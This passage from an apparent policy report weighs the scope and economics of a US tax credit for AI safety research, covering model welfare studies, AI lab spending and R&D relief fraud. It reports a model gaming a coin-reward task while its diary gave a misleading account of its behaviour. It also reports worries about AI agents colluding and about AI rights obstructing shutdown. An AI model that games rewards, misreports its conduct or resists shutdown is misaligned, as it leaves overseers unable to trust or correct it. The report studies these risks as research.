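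Independent researchers can also find valuable data elsewhere. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company, and found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Using data Anthropic had published on how people use Claude, they also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks for people rather than help with them. Anthropic's usage figures alone could not have shown as much about jobs, but the economists could make this second finding only because Anthropic had released them.

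Research on delusions and emotional reliance has no equivalent of ADP. A grant does not oblige OpenAI to share conversations, and if access is voluntary, the company can decide who gets it. Social media researchers faced this problem when Meta worked with outside academics on experiments during the 2020 American election. Michael Wagner, the project's independent monitor, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy in *Independence by Permission* (2023). He did not recommend the arrangement as a model, because the academics depended on Meta for access and for knowing what data existed.

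Congress could combine the two approaches by giving a credit only when an independent institution does the study, chooses the methods and has the right to publish, while the company supplies the data under privacy safeguards. The Internal Revenue Code already treats some outside research similarly. A company that pays a university, a federal laboratory or an eligible small business for energy research can count 100% of the cost, instead of the usual 65% for contract research. An equivalent rule for social harm would reward companies for opening their data, which is the one thing here that a grant cannot buy. Participation would still be voluntary, however, and companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to take part. To get evidence from those companies too, lawmakers will have to legally require them to provide access to their data.

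## Model welfare research

Model welfare research deals with possible harm to AI systems themselves, unlike fairness, privacy and social-harm research, which deals with harm to people. Anthropic now publishes welfare assessments of its models, and several states have passed laws on a closely related question, so anyone drafting a scope clause should expect questions about model welfare.

Welfare is what is good for someone for their own sake. Fresh oil isn't good for a car in this sense, because nothing matters to a car. Nobody knows whether anything matters to a language model. Researchers cannot observe a model's experiences, if it has any, so they mostly study its choices and what it writes about itself.

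### Tests of preferences and self-reports

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether models choose the topics they say they like. They first asked three Claude models hundreds of times what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding. The researchers then built a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, another had coding problems, the third had repetitive tasks, and the fourth had criticism that belittled the model.

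In some sessions the model could explore freely. In others, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the favourite room and 2 to enter the criticism room. In a third set, the researchers paid the model 2 coins to enter the favourite room and 20 to enter the criticism room. The table gives the average number of letters each model read in those two rooms, with the favourite room first.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Criticism room pays most |
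|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

Opus 4 read more letters in its favourite room throughout, even at ten times the price. Sonnet 4 had a clearer favourite in free exploration but switched to criticism when that paid best, and Sonnet 3.7 showed little preference for its supposed favourite. These results are weak evidence about welfare. The coins could only open doors, so a model had little reason to save or collect them, and each figure is an average of only ten sessions. A preference for discussing consciousness may also just reflect how Anthropic trained the models.

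Tagliabue and Dung also gave four models a 42-question survey that psychologists use to measure people's autonomy, personal growth and sense of purpose. They repeated it with changes that should not matter, such as telling the model to add a flower emoji after every word or to dislike cats, and these changes generally altered the ratings. Most other models they tried were unusable because they often refused the questions, some up to 100% of the time. They attribute the refusals to training that discourages models from describing themselves as having feelings. If a model has been trained to deny having feelings or to complain of suffering, its statements are not evidence either way. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether their methods measure welfare.

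A stricter test compares a model's report about its internal states with the states themselves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activations that correspond to a concept, such as shouting, and added them to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the answer. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that the model has some access to its internal states, though it usually fails to report them, but it does not show that the model is conscious.

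Anthropic also takes precautions that require little effort, before research has settled whether models have welfare. In August 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. The model is supposed to do this only as a last resort, and the user can start a new conversation immediately. Three months later Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so retiring a model would not mean deleting it.

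### Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, along with findings from an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* lists the methods, including automated and manual interviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment, and experiments on which tasks the model chose and what it would trade for them. Anthropic found no sign of deep distress and judged that Mythos Preview was probably its most psychologically stable model so far.

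Anthropic had both moral and practical reasons for the assessment. According to *Section 5*, a summary of the card's welfare chapter, the company thinks distress might cause a model to act against its developer's intentions. If so, some welfare research is also alignment research, whether or not the model feels anything.

The interviews are the least reliable part of the welfare assessments. *Fable and Mythos model welfare*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, reports that Mythos Preview told Anthropic's welfare team that the company's assessments were untrustworthy. The assessments are unreliable if the model was right, but even a mistaken answer would weaken them, because they depend partly on the model's statements about its own welfare, which would then deserve less weight.

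### Whether "harm" includes harm to an AI system

Whether model welfare counts as safety research can depend on one phrase in the definition of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two wordings of their harm definition, the broadest of the three they compare. AI safety aims to prevent or reduce "the harms caused by AI systems" in their abstract, but "harms from AI systems' development and deployment" in their formal definition.

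The first phrase leaves out harm to AI systems. If training makes a model suffer, the developer causes the harm and the model is the victim. The second phrase may include this harm, because it covers harm from the process of building AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention harm to workers who process training data, which a company causes before the system is finished. A model that suffered during training would also be harmed by that process.

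They probably did not intend this reading. They discuss harm to people, societies and the environment, but never to AI itself. The omission doesn't seem to reflect hostility to the idea, since Tagliabue and Dung cite Kirk-Giannini as a co-author of a separate work arguing that some current AI systems have welfare.

Even the second phrase might exclude much of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add in a footnote that safety research generally takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it, and that work questioning those assumptions often belongs elsewhere. By that standard, AI safety would include a study of how to reduce models' suffering but not a study of whether they can suffer. Yet the excluded study should come first, because a company can't sensibly reduce suffering without some reason to think it exists.

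If the credit does not define "harm", a tax official would probably read it as harm to people, since American law does not treat software as a victim. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "harm to people" to exclude model welfare, or by naming model welfare to include it.

### The case for a subsidy

If AI systems can suffer harm, the company that causes it has unusually little reason to care. A model can't sue, as a rejected job applicant can, or vote for stricter rules, as people who live near a polluting factory can. It also can't resign or buy from a competitor. The harm would affect its developer only if it made the product worse or upset customers. It would therefore be an externality, and economists' usual case for a subsidy would apply.

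Whether AI systems can have experiences is very uncertain, but many specialists take the possibility seriously. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. According to the article, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The survey therefore supports studying the question more than it supports assuming that today's models suffer.

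Sceptics would benefit from the answer too. A society that wrongly treated models as conscious might needlessly give up useful tools or accept new restrictions. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue strongly against legal rights for AI and recommend that developers use neural networks with minimal capacity for consciousness. To follow that advice, developers would need research into which designs have the least capacity.

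Several methods would also help against catastrophic risk. Lindsey's experiment tests whether a model reports its internal states accurately, which is useful for finding out whether a model is hiding its aims. The coin experiment exposed a familiar safety problem. Some models collected coins by repeatedly entering the best-paid room without reading anything. In one session Sonnet 4 collected 1,162 coins this way while writing in its diary about an almost magnetic attraction to confronting criticism. A developer who relied on the diary would have misunderstood what the model was doing.

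### Why success is hard to audit

An inspector has no independent way to check a company's claim that its research has made a model happier, and the company can change the evidence by changing the model's training. In July 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, discussed that model's estimates of the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter in themselves. When Anthropic gave the model a draft of its system card and extensive internal documents, the estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. Training could presumably change the estimate more than these documents did.

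This objection is less damaging to a research credit than it first appears, because a credit pays for the work whatever the result, and an inspector can verify that a company ran an experiment with rooms and coins. Separating welfare research from product development would be harder. Customers like a calm, cheerful assistant, so a company could describe ordinary work on a chatbot's personality as improving the model's wellbeing. The law could limit such relabelling by requiring a stated hypothesis, a comparison group and published results.

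The existing American definition of research would divide the field oddly. Experiments on activations are computer science and would probably qualify. Philosophical work on what makes something a moral patient would be excluded as humanities research, although the experiments depend on it. A survey borrowed from human psychology could be classified either way.

### The conflict with safety measures

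Developers control AI systems with methods that would be troubling if used on people. They confine models, watch their internal processing, deceive them with staged tests, retrain them when they misbehave and shut them down. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) conclude that the conflict between safety and welfare is real and moderately strong. They recommend looking first for measures that serve both goals, such as better ways to understand models, and preparing to make trade-offs where no such measures exist.

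Critics worry that concern for models will lead to the wrong choices in those trade-offs. Mustafa Suleyman, writing as head of Microsoft AI in August 2025, called work on model welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He expected it to deepen users' delusions that chatbots are conscious and to start a damaging campaign for AI rights. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) describes AI systems as "internally hollow" and argues that developers must not train them to behave as if they had rights or feelings. Hoel and Aguirre say that a growing commitment to AI welfare adds to the pressure for AI rights, and they fear that almost any such rights would gradually lead to human disempowerment.

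The most concrete fear is that rights for AI would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) list Suleyman, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and Max Tegmark among those who share this worry. They reply that American law already balances one party's rights against another's safety. Even if some future AI had a right to continued existence, they argue, the law could allow a reversible shutdown that saved its weights and current state. They accept that permanent deletion would be harder to justify. But their argument is about what courts should do, and a developer facing an emergency might not have time to wait for a ruling.

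Research on model welfare doesn't commit anyone to granting models rights, just as research on animal pain doesn't commit a government to granting animals legal rights. Welfare research can also affect safety before any court is involved. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether models act as if other models' welfare matters. It placed five leading models in seven settings where AI systems worked together, and varied factors such as the other model's identity, size and expressed distress.

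Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most concern. It was the most likely to support a distressed assistant model and to build protections into experiments on other models, such as a way for them to leave. Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more concern for copies of their own model family than for others. Cassel and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they can't tell whether concern for welfare caused that behaviour.

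They warn that such concern could help AI agents cooperate in useful work but could also make misaligned agents more likely to help each other. An AI researcher that lets its subjects leave might also ruin a safety test meant to show how a model behaves under pressure. Developers who hope to use AI systems to supervise others would want to know about both effects, so this study would have a good claim even to a narrow credit, despite its title.

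### Laws against AI personhood

Taxpayers may refuse to pay for the welfare of software. There is little direct evidence of how they would react, but state legislation offers some clues. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts twelve states where lawmakers have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare AI non-conscious, or do both. Four of these bills have become law. A legal person can hold rights and duties, as a company does, without being human or conscious.

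| State | What the measure does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and the environment | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI, among other things | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Law since 2024; challenged in court |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Enacted in 2026 |
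| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI | Passed the House in March 2026 but stalled |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient and denies it personhood | Unlikely to pass this year |
| Kentucky | Denies personhood to AI and stops people using it as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

The Oklahoma House passed its bill, HB 3546, by 94 votes to 2. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action on the bill after April, but Maynard said he may bring back some of his AI proposals (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Trau reported in November that Ohio lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline (*Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026). Denying AI personhood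 has support from both parties. Maynard is a Republican, and the Kentucky sponsor, Adrielle Camuel, is a Democrat (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

These votes are weaker evidence of lawmakers' views on model welfare than they seem. The early laws were mainly a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers, and AI was almost an afterthought. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of excluded entities, which includes both AI and the weather. Many sponsors of the newer bills want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and some have religious reasons. Someone could support these bills for any of those reasons and still want to know whether models can suffer.

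None of the personhood laws forbids research or limits its funding. The Regulatory Review warns that they could still discourage it, and compares them to a 1996 federal law that barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its money to promote gun control. That law did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, because the 1996 law governed a federal agency's budget and the personhood laws do not. Still, a member of Congress who proposed a tax credit for model welfare would have to explain it to voters in states whose legislatures have just declared the question settled. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, found almost no organised opposition to them, so that member could not count on many allies.

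### How much money is at stake

No one appears to have published how much AI companies spend on model welfare in total, but the available evidence suggests they spend very little. Tagliabue and Dung's study had only two authors, and the 21,168 short answers in its survey probably cost a few hundred dollars to generate at 2025 prices.

In a hypothetical example meant as a generous upper estimate, five companies each employ ten people on model welfare at $1 million a person, including computing, and so spend $50 million a year. A 25% credit would cost the government $12.5 million. The same credit on one developer's $100 million alignment budget would cost twice as much.

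Some of the $12.5 million would fund work that Anthropic already does, because it assesses its models' welfare without a credit. The extra research would have to come from other companies, and a company that considers the subject absurd or embarrassing is unlikely to change its mind because a credit covers a quarter of the cost. Grants to universities could pay for philosophical work and for experiments on open models, whose internals anyone can examine, but not for tests that need access to a company's private models.

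The cost of the credit could rise sharply if it covered caring for models as well as studying them. A developer could run thousands of copies of a model on topics it seemed to prefer, call this a welfare trial and claim a quarter of the computing bill. Any credit for model welfare would need to exclude the cost of continuing such welfare measures after the experiment testing them ends.

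## What a wider scope costs and what it buys

Every kind of research Congress adds to the credit costs tax revenue, and some of that revenue will pay for work companies had already planned. The return on the rest depends on how much more research companies do when the credit lowers its price, and on how much that extra research helps other people. Economists have estimated the first effect for research in general, but nobody appears to have measured it for AI safety research, since no credit for that has existed.

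### How much research a credit buys

The basic calculation needs three numbers. *S* is what companies would spend on qualifying research without a credit, *c* is the credit rate, and *e* is the price response, meaning the percentage by which research grows when its price falls by 1%. Then:

*new research ≈ e × c × S*

*lost revenue = c × (S + new research)*

Dividing the lost revenue by the new research gives the price the government pays for each extra dollar of research:

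*revenue lost per dollar of new research = (1 + e × c) ÷ e*

Suppose companies already spend $100 million a year on qualifying research and Congress offers a 25% credit.

| Price response (*e*) | New research | Lost revenue | Revenue lost per new dollar | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 million | $31.3 million | $1.25 | 20% |
| 0.4 | $10 million | $27.5 million | $2.75 | 9% |
| 0.3 | $7.5 million | $26.9 million | $3.58 | 7% |
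| 0.1 | $2.5 million | $25.6 million | $10.25 | 2% |

Even when companies respond well, with an *e* of 1, four-fifths of the spending that earns the credit would have happened without it. The cost to the government barely depends on *e*, but the amount of new research varies tenfold. Congress could therefore predict the credit's cost much better than how much new research it would produce.

The older American estimate is about a dollar of research per dollar of credit, which puts *e* at around 1. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1999 review by Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen as one source for it. In 2012, Laura Tyson and Greg Linden reviewed eleven studies and found a much weaker effect in the credit's first few years, then between $0.95 and $2.96 of research per dollar of credit from 1985 to 1997.

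Newer evidence is less encouraging for a credit aimed at big AI developers. In 2020 Silvia Appelt and colleagues published an analysis of company tax records from 20 countries, not including the United States, for 2000 to 2017. On average, a euro of tax relief led to 1.4 euros of research, but only 0.4 euros at companies with 250 or more employees. They thought the gap depended less on the number of employees than on how much research a company was doing when it first received relief. Leading AI developers do a great deal of research, so 0.4 is probably the better guide to their behaviour. At that rate, a new dollar of research would cost the government about $2.75.

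Even these estimates may be too generous. Hall and Van Reenen warned that companies had an incentive to reclassify other spending as research, which would make the credit look more effective than it was. Higher pay can have the same effect. Wages made up 70% of the spending that companies claimed under the American credit in 2014. If an AI lab responds to a safety credit by raising the pay of its 100 safety researchers from $1 million to $1.1 million each, its qualifying spending grows by $10 million even though it does no more research.

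A narrow credit is more likely to raise pay, because few people can do research on controlling advanced models and training more researchers takes time. A broad credit could draw on the many academics who already study fairness and privacy. This advantage would shrink as more people moved into catastrophic-risk research.

### Which research gives the best return

Lawmakers choosing between kinds of research need to know how much good each dollar of lost revenue does for people outside the company. If *b* is the benefit to others from one dollar of new research, then:

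*benefit to others per dollar of revenue = b × e ÷ (1 + e × c)*

The figures for *b* and *e* below are invented, but they are consistent with the earlier examples of each kind of work. The credit rate is 25%.

| Kind of research | Benefit to others per new dollar (*b*) | Price response (*e*) | Benefit to others per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling models that evade oversight | $10 | 0.3 | $2.79 |
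| New methods for finding or removing bias | $2 | 1 | $1.60 |
| Studies of how chatbots affect their users | $5 | 0.3 | $1.40 |
| Alignment work that a company needs for its products | $4 | 0.2 | $0.76 |
| Bias audits that the law already requires | $0.50 | 0.1 | $0.05 |

On these numbers, a dollar of tax credit does more good when it supports new work on bias than when it supports product-related alignment. A dollar spent on the alignment work itself does twice as much good, but the company would have done most of that work without the credit. Control research ranks first only because its benefits are so large. A developer gains little from it, so a 25% credit makes few of these projects worth doing.

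Some evidence supports the more modest values of *b*. According to the Congressional Research Service, many studies have found that the total returns to research are two to four times the returns to the company that pays for it. That implies a benefit to others of $1 to $3 for each dollar the company gains. No comparable evidence supports the $10 value. Model welfare has no row because the benefit might be to the models themselves, and nobody can put a value on that without knowing whether they have interests.

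When the figure is below $1, the company keeps the rest of the money. The government is paying for research that the company had already planned, which frees up cash the company can spend on anything, including more capable models. But Congress has to raise that money from other taxpayers, and could have used it for grants.

Two invented cases show how much the choice of scope depends on the price response (*e*). In both, companies already spend $100 million on catastrophic-risk research and $200 million on fairness, privacy and the other subjects of a broad credit. An additional dollar of research is worth $5 to others if spent on catastrophic risk and $2 if spent on the other subjects. In case A, companies respond strongly to a subsidy for catastrophic-risk research (*e* = 1) and weakly to one for the other subjects (*e* = 0.3). In case B, they would fund nearly all their catastrophic-risk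 research without a subsidy (*e* = 0.1) but respond strongly to one for the other subjects (*e* = 1).

| | Lost revenue | New research | Benefit to others | Benefit per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, narrow credit | $31.3 million | $25 million | $125 million | $4.00 |
| Case A, broad credit | $85 million | $40 million | $155 million | $1.82 |
| Case B, narrow credit | $25.6 million | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | $0.49 |
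| Case B, broad credit | $88.1 million | $52.5 million | $112.5 million | $1.28 |

The narrow credit is clearly better than the wider one in case A, where widening it costs another $53.8 million and adds only $30 million of benefit. In case B the narrow credit is worse, even though catastrophic-risk research is still more valuable than the other kind. The best credit in that case would exclude catastrophic-risk research.

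Someone who fears human extinction could reasonably reject the $5 figure. In case B, a new dollar of catastrophic-risk research would have to be worth about $16.40 to others to match the other subjects. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If $1 million of research reduces its probability by one in a million, the expected benefit is $10 million, or $10 per dollar. If it reduces the probability by one in 100,000, the benefit is $100 per dollar, and the narrow credit is the better choice even though companies barely respond to it. Nobody can measure probabilities that precisely, so people with different views of the risk will keep getting different answers from the same formula.

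Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues from economic theory that customers and courts do more to make companies careful about faulty products and small risks than about catastrophes that hit outsiders. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns. Like Arbel, he expects rivals' free-riding to discourage safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and he proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks.

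His argument supports a high *b* for catastrophic-risk research, but not a high *e*. A developer that would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe gains little by preventing one, and with a 25% credit it would still pay three-quarters of the cost of the research.

For ordinary harms, the gap may lie with the companies that build the models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer rents its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays for the accident. Both the agency and the developer can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training, but with diminishing returns. For example, if the accident costs that training can remove fall with the square root of the amount of data, halving them takes four times as much data.

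Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, since a firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because its safety training helps every agency but it recovers only part of that value through its fees. If the model is right, there is a case for subsidising developers' work on everyday problems such as toxic or unqualified answers, and less of a case for subsidising the businesses that use their AI.

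The result may not apply to hiring, because a rejected applicant is not the employer's customer and seldom discovers the bias. Employers then bear little of the harm from discrimination, unlike Tsoy's travel agencies. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, so his model cannot show whether an ordinary harm deserves the money more than a catastrophic one.

### How much larger the credit would become

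A wider scope increases *S*, the planned spending on which the government pays. Silva and Oduro's counts of conference papers give one rough estimate of how much. If companies' spending followed the same pattern as the papers, a credit covering both safety and ethics research would have a base 2.9 times as large as one covering safety alone.

Suppose Congress sets aside a fixed sum, just enough to pay a 25% credit on the narrow base, and divides it among companies in proportion to their claims. Each category of research added to the base then lowers the rate for every company.

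| Scope | Papers, 2020–2025 | Size compared with safety alone | Credit rate under the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2,182 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Plus fairness and discrimination (1,778) | 3,960 | 1.8 | 13.8% |
| Plus privacy and surveillance (976) | 4,936 | 2.3 | 11.1% |
| Plus governance and law (183) | 5,119 | 2.3 | 10.7% |
| Plus all other ethics research (1,289) | 6,408 | 2.9 | 8.5% |

Fairness accounts for most of the dilution. Governance hardly affects the rate, so the argument against including it is that the credit might subsidise lobbying. Model welfare would add nothing on this measure, since Silva and Oduro already count it as safety and found only one paper on it.

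The figure of 2.9 is probably too high for a credit starting now, because safety research has grown so quickly. Including ethics would have made the base ten times as large based on papers from 2020 alone, but only 1.9 times as large based on those from 2025. The 2025 ratio puts the capped rate at 12.8%. Roytburg and Miller's wider definition of safety also lowers the figure. By their counts, the base of a broad credit would be only about 1.8 times that of a narrow credit that admitted papers that cover both safety and ethics.

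Under a fixed cap, a wider scope does not necessarily change how much new research the government gets. If every field has the same price response and *e* is 1, a 25% credit on $100 million and an 8.5% credit on $294 million both produce roughly $25 million of new research. All of it is safety research under the narrow credit, while under the broad credit about $8.5 million goes to safety and the rest to the other fields. Without a cap, safety research would still grow by $25 million and the other fields would add $49 million, but the annual cost would rise from $31.3 million to about $92 million.

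Sharing a capped sum also makes the credit less effective, because no company knows its rate until all the others have claimed. A developer deciding in January whether to hire a research team might receive 20% of the cost or 8%, and a cautious finance department will assume the lower figure. Separate rates or caps for each field would at least keep a surge of privacy claims from lowering the rate for alignment.

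The paper counts are a poor guide to spending in general, and they probably exaggerate what ethics research costs. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of safety papers, but 2.2% of ethics papers, examine the inside of a model, which can take a lot of computing power. Ethics researchers are more likely to study people, which is usually cheaper. Many ethics papers also concern subjects on which companies spend little, such as philosophical foundations (313 papers) and involving communities in design (94). However, the counts may understate spending on privacy and compliance, because companies' budgets for these can be enormous even when little of the work leads to a paper.

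### What AI companies spend

Direct figures on safety spending would be much better than paper counts, but AI companies publish very few. The most detailed recent accounts come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 2 November before a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, draws on the filing and puts the developer's spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $9.9 billion of that came in the third quarter, more than the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives for the whole first half. Neither Sacra nor EconoTimes gives a figure for safety research.

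If 1% of the $18.8 billion total went to safety, a 25% credit on that $188 million would be worth $47 million. Most of the computing serves customers or trains new models, and no one outside the company can tell how much of the rest is for safety. The nearest thing to a benchmark is Arbel's estimate of 1% to 2% for OpenAI's disbanded superalignment team.

Anthropic might not benefit from the credit immediately because, by Sacra's account, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the nine months. The existing research credit lets companies without taxable profits carry unused amounts forward for up to 20 years. Treasury economists cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that companies would eventually use credits worth only 82% of their face value, after allowing for the delay. That would make a 25% credit worth about 20.5% on average. Google and Meta, which have large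 advertising profits, could use theirs immediately.

Spending on privacy and user safety is large and easier to find. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme since 2019, or nearly $1.5 billion a year. In 2021 the company, then called Facebook, said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. Much of this money paid for content moderators, compliance staff and routine engineering, which are not research in the ordinary sense.

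If Meta could present a tenth of its annual privacy spending as qualifying research, a 25% credit would pay it about $36 million a year. Including privacy could therefore cost far more than one would expect from the number of papers. How much more would depend on how strictly the IRS separated research from compliance.

### Paying for research that companies had planned

The worked example in ARI's proposal shows how easily a credit's value can change by a factor of five. Haykel imagines a developer called Matrix with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research spending. He takes 25% of that spending, or $10 million, and describes it as income that Matrix would not pay tax on.

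| | Tax bill at 21% | Saving | Saving as a share of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | $210 million | None | None |
| $10 million of income exempt from tax | $207.9 million | $2.1 million | 5.25% |
| $10 million tax credit | $200 million | $10 million | 25% |

With a price response of 0.4, Matrix would add about $840,000 of research under the exemption and $4 million under the credit. ARI calls its proposal a 25% tax credit, so it presumably wants the larger figures, but a bill that copied the example's wording would produce the smaller ones.

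ARI's rule that a company's spending must rise each year does little to stop the credit from paying for existing work, because once a company passes that test, the credit applies to everything it spends. Suppose Matrix spent $39 million last year and had always planned to spend $40 million this year. It would collect $10 million without doing any research it hadn't already planned.

The rule also treats companies that spend the same amount over time very differently. A developer that spends $40 million every year never qualifies because its spending never rises, while one that alternates between $30 million and $50 million collects $12.5 million every second year. Companies would quickly learn to delay purchases of computing time from December to January.

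A fast-growing AI company would easily pass the test. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the same period of 2026. Safety spending that grew at the same rate would have more than quadrupled. The company could have halved the share of its budget that went to safety and still qualified for a credit on the full amount.

Paying only for the increase would be much cheaper. If Matrix raised its research spending from $36 million to $40 million, a 25% credit on the difference would cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and Matrix would still receive 25 cents for one more dollar of research that year. The Congressional Research Service considers such credits more efficient in principle, though it thinks poorly of the baseline rules in the existing American credit.

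Because the baseline is the previous year's spending, an extra dollar of research this year earns Matrix 25 cents but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. Matrix gains little except the use of the money for a year. A baseline that rose with the company's total research budget would avoid this problem. It would also stop ordinary growth from qualifying, because the company would have to increase safety's share of its research.

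### How much relabelling to expect

The best-known estimate of relabelling comes from China, where high-technology companies could cut their corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% by spending more than a set share of their sales on research. Many companies reported just enough research spending to pass the threshold, and their other administrative expenses dropped at the same point, which suggests that they had relabelled some of those expenses as research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Zhao Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

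Relabelling on that scale would raise the cost of each genuine new dollar by about a third. At a 25% rate, the government would pay roughly $1.65 instead of $1.25 if *e* was 1, and $3.63 instead of $2.75 if *e* was 0.4. Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit where relabelling is common. That gives some support to ARI's idea that companies should have to pass a test before receiving anything. But the Chinese threshold was a share of sales, so a company could not pass it just by growing.

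Britain underestimated the problem for years. HMRC used to put error and fraud in its research reliefs at 3.6% of their cost. It then began auditing a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies and raised its estimate for 2020–21 to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, as the accountants' body ICAEW reported. The auditors rejected a quarter of the claims outright because the companies had done no qualifying research, and found that another 19% claimed too much for real research. Fewer than 10% showed signs of fraud, so carelessness and optimism probably explain most of the bad claims.

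HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) estimates that the cost of error and fraud was slightly worse the following year, 2021–22, at £1.3 billion, or 17.6% of all relief. The think tank Tax Policy Associates (2024) added up HMRC's estimates for the four years to 2023–24 and got £4.1 billion. It put the total since 2013–14 at up to £10 billion, assuming the problem had grown steadily from nothing.

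Advisers who worked for a share of the payout encouraged many of these claims. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* calls the worst of them "claims farms" and says they used hard-sell tactics to persuade businesses to claim for doubtful spending. In HMRC's illustration, an adviser persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes is research. The restaurant receives £4,000 and the adviser takes £1,600 of it. A year later, the restaurant has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. The blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026) cites a claim for research relief that included footballers' wages.

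HMRC has since brought the losses down. It increased its compliance staff for these reliefs from about 100 to more than 500, made every claimant submit details of the research, and stopped most advisers from receiving their clients' payments directly. Its estimate of the losses fell to 9.9% for 2022–23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and to 5.9%, or £481 million, for 2024–25, according to the accountancy firm BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*. TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* argues that governments should design reliefs to prevent bad claims from the beginning. Congress could do this more easily than HMRC could, because it has not yet written the rules for an AI safety credit.

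The British figures probably overstate the risk of error and fraud in a credit that only leading AI developers could claim. In 2021–22 the error and fraud rate was 25.8% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies but 4.6% in the scheme that larger companies used. HMRC can review every claim from its largest taxpayers, and the IRS could do the same for a handful of AI labs. However, a lab's errors would be harder to spot than a restaurant's, because even its ineligible spending would look like research.

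### Whether a broad credit is easier to abuse

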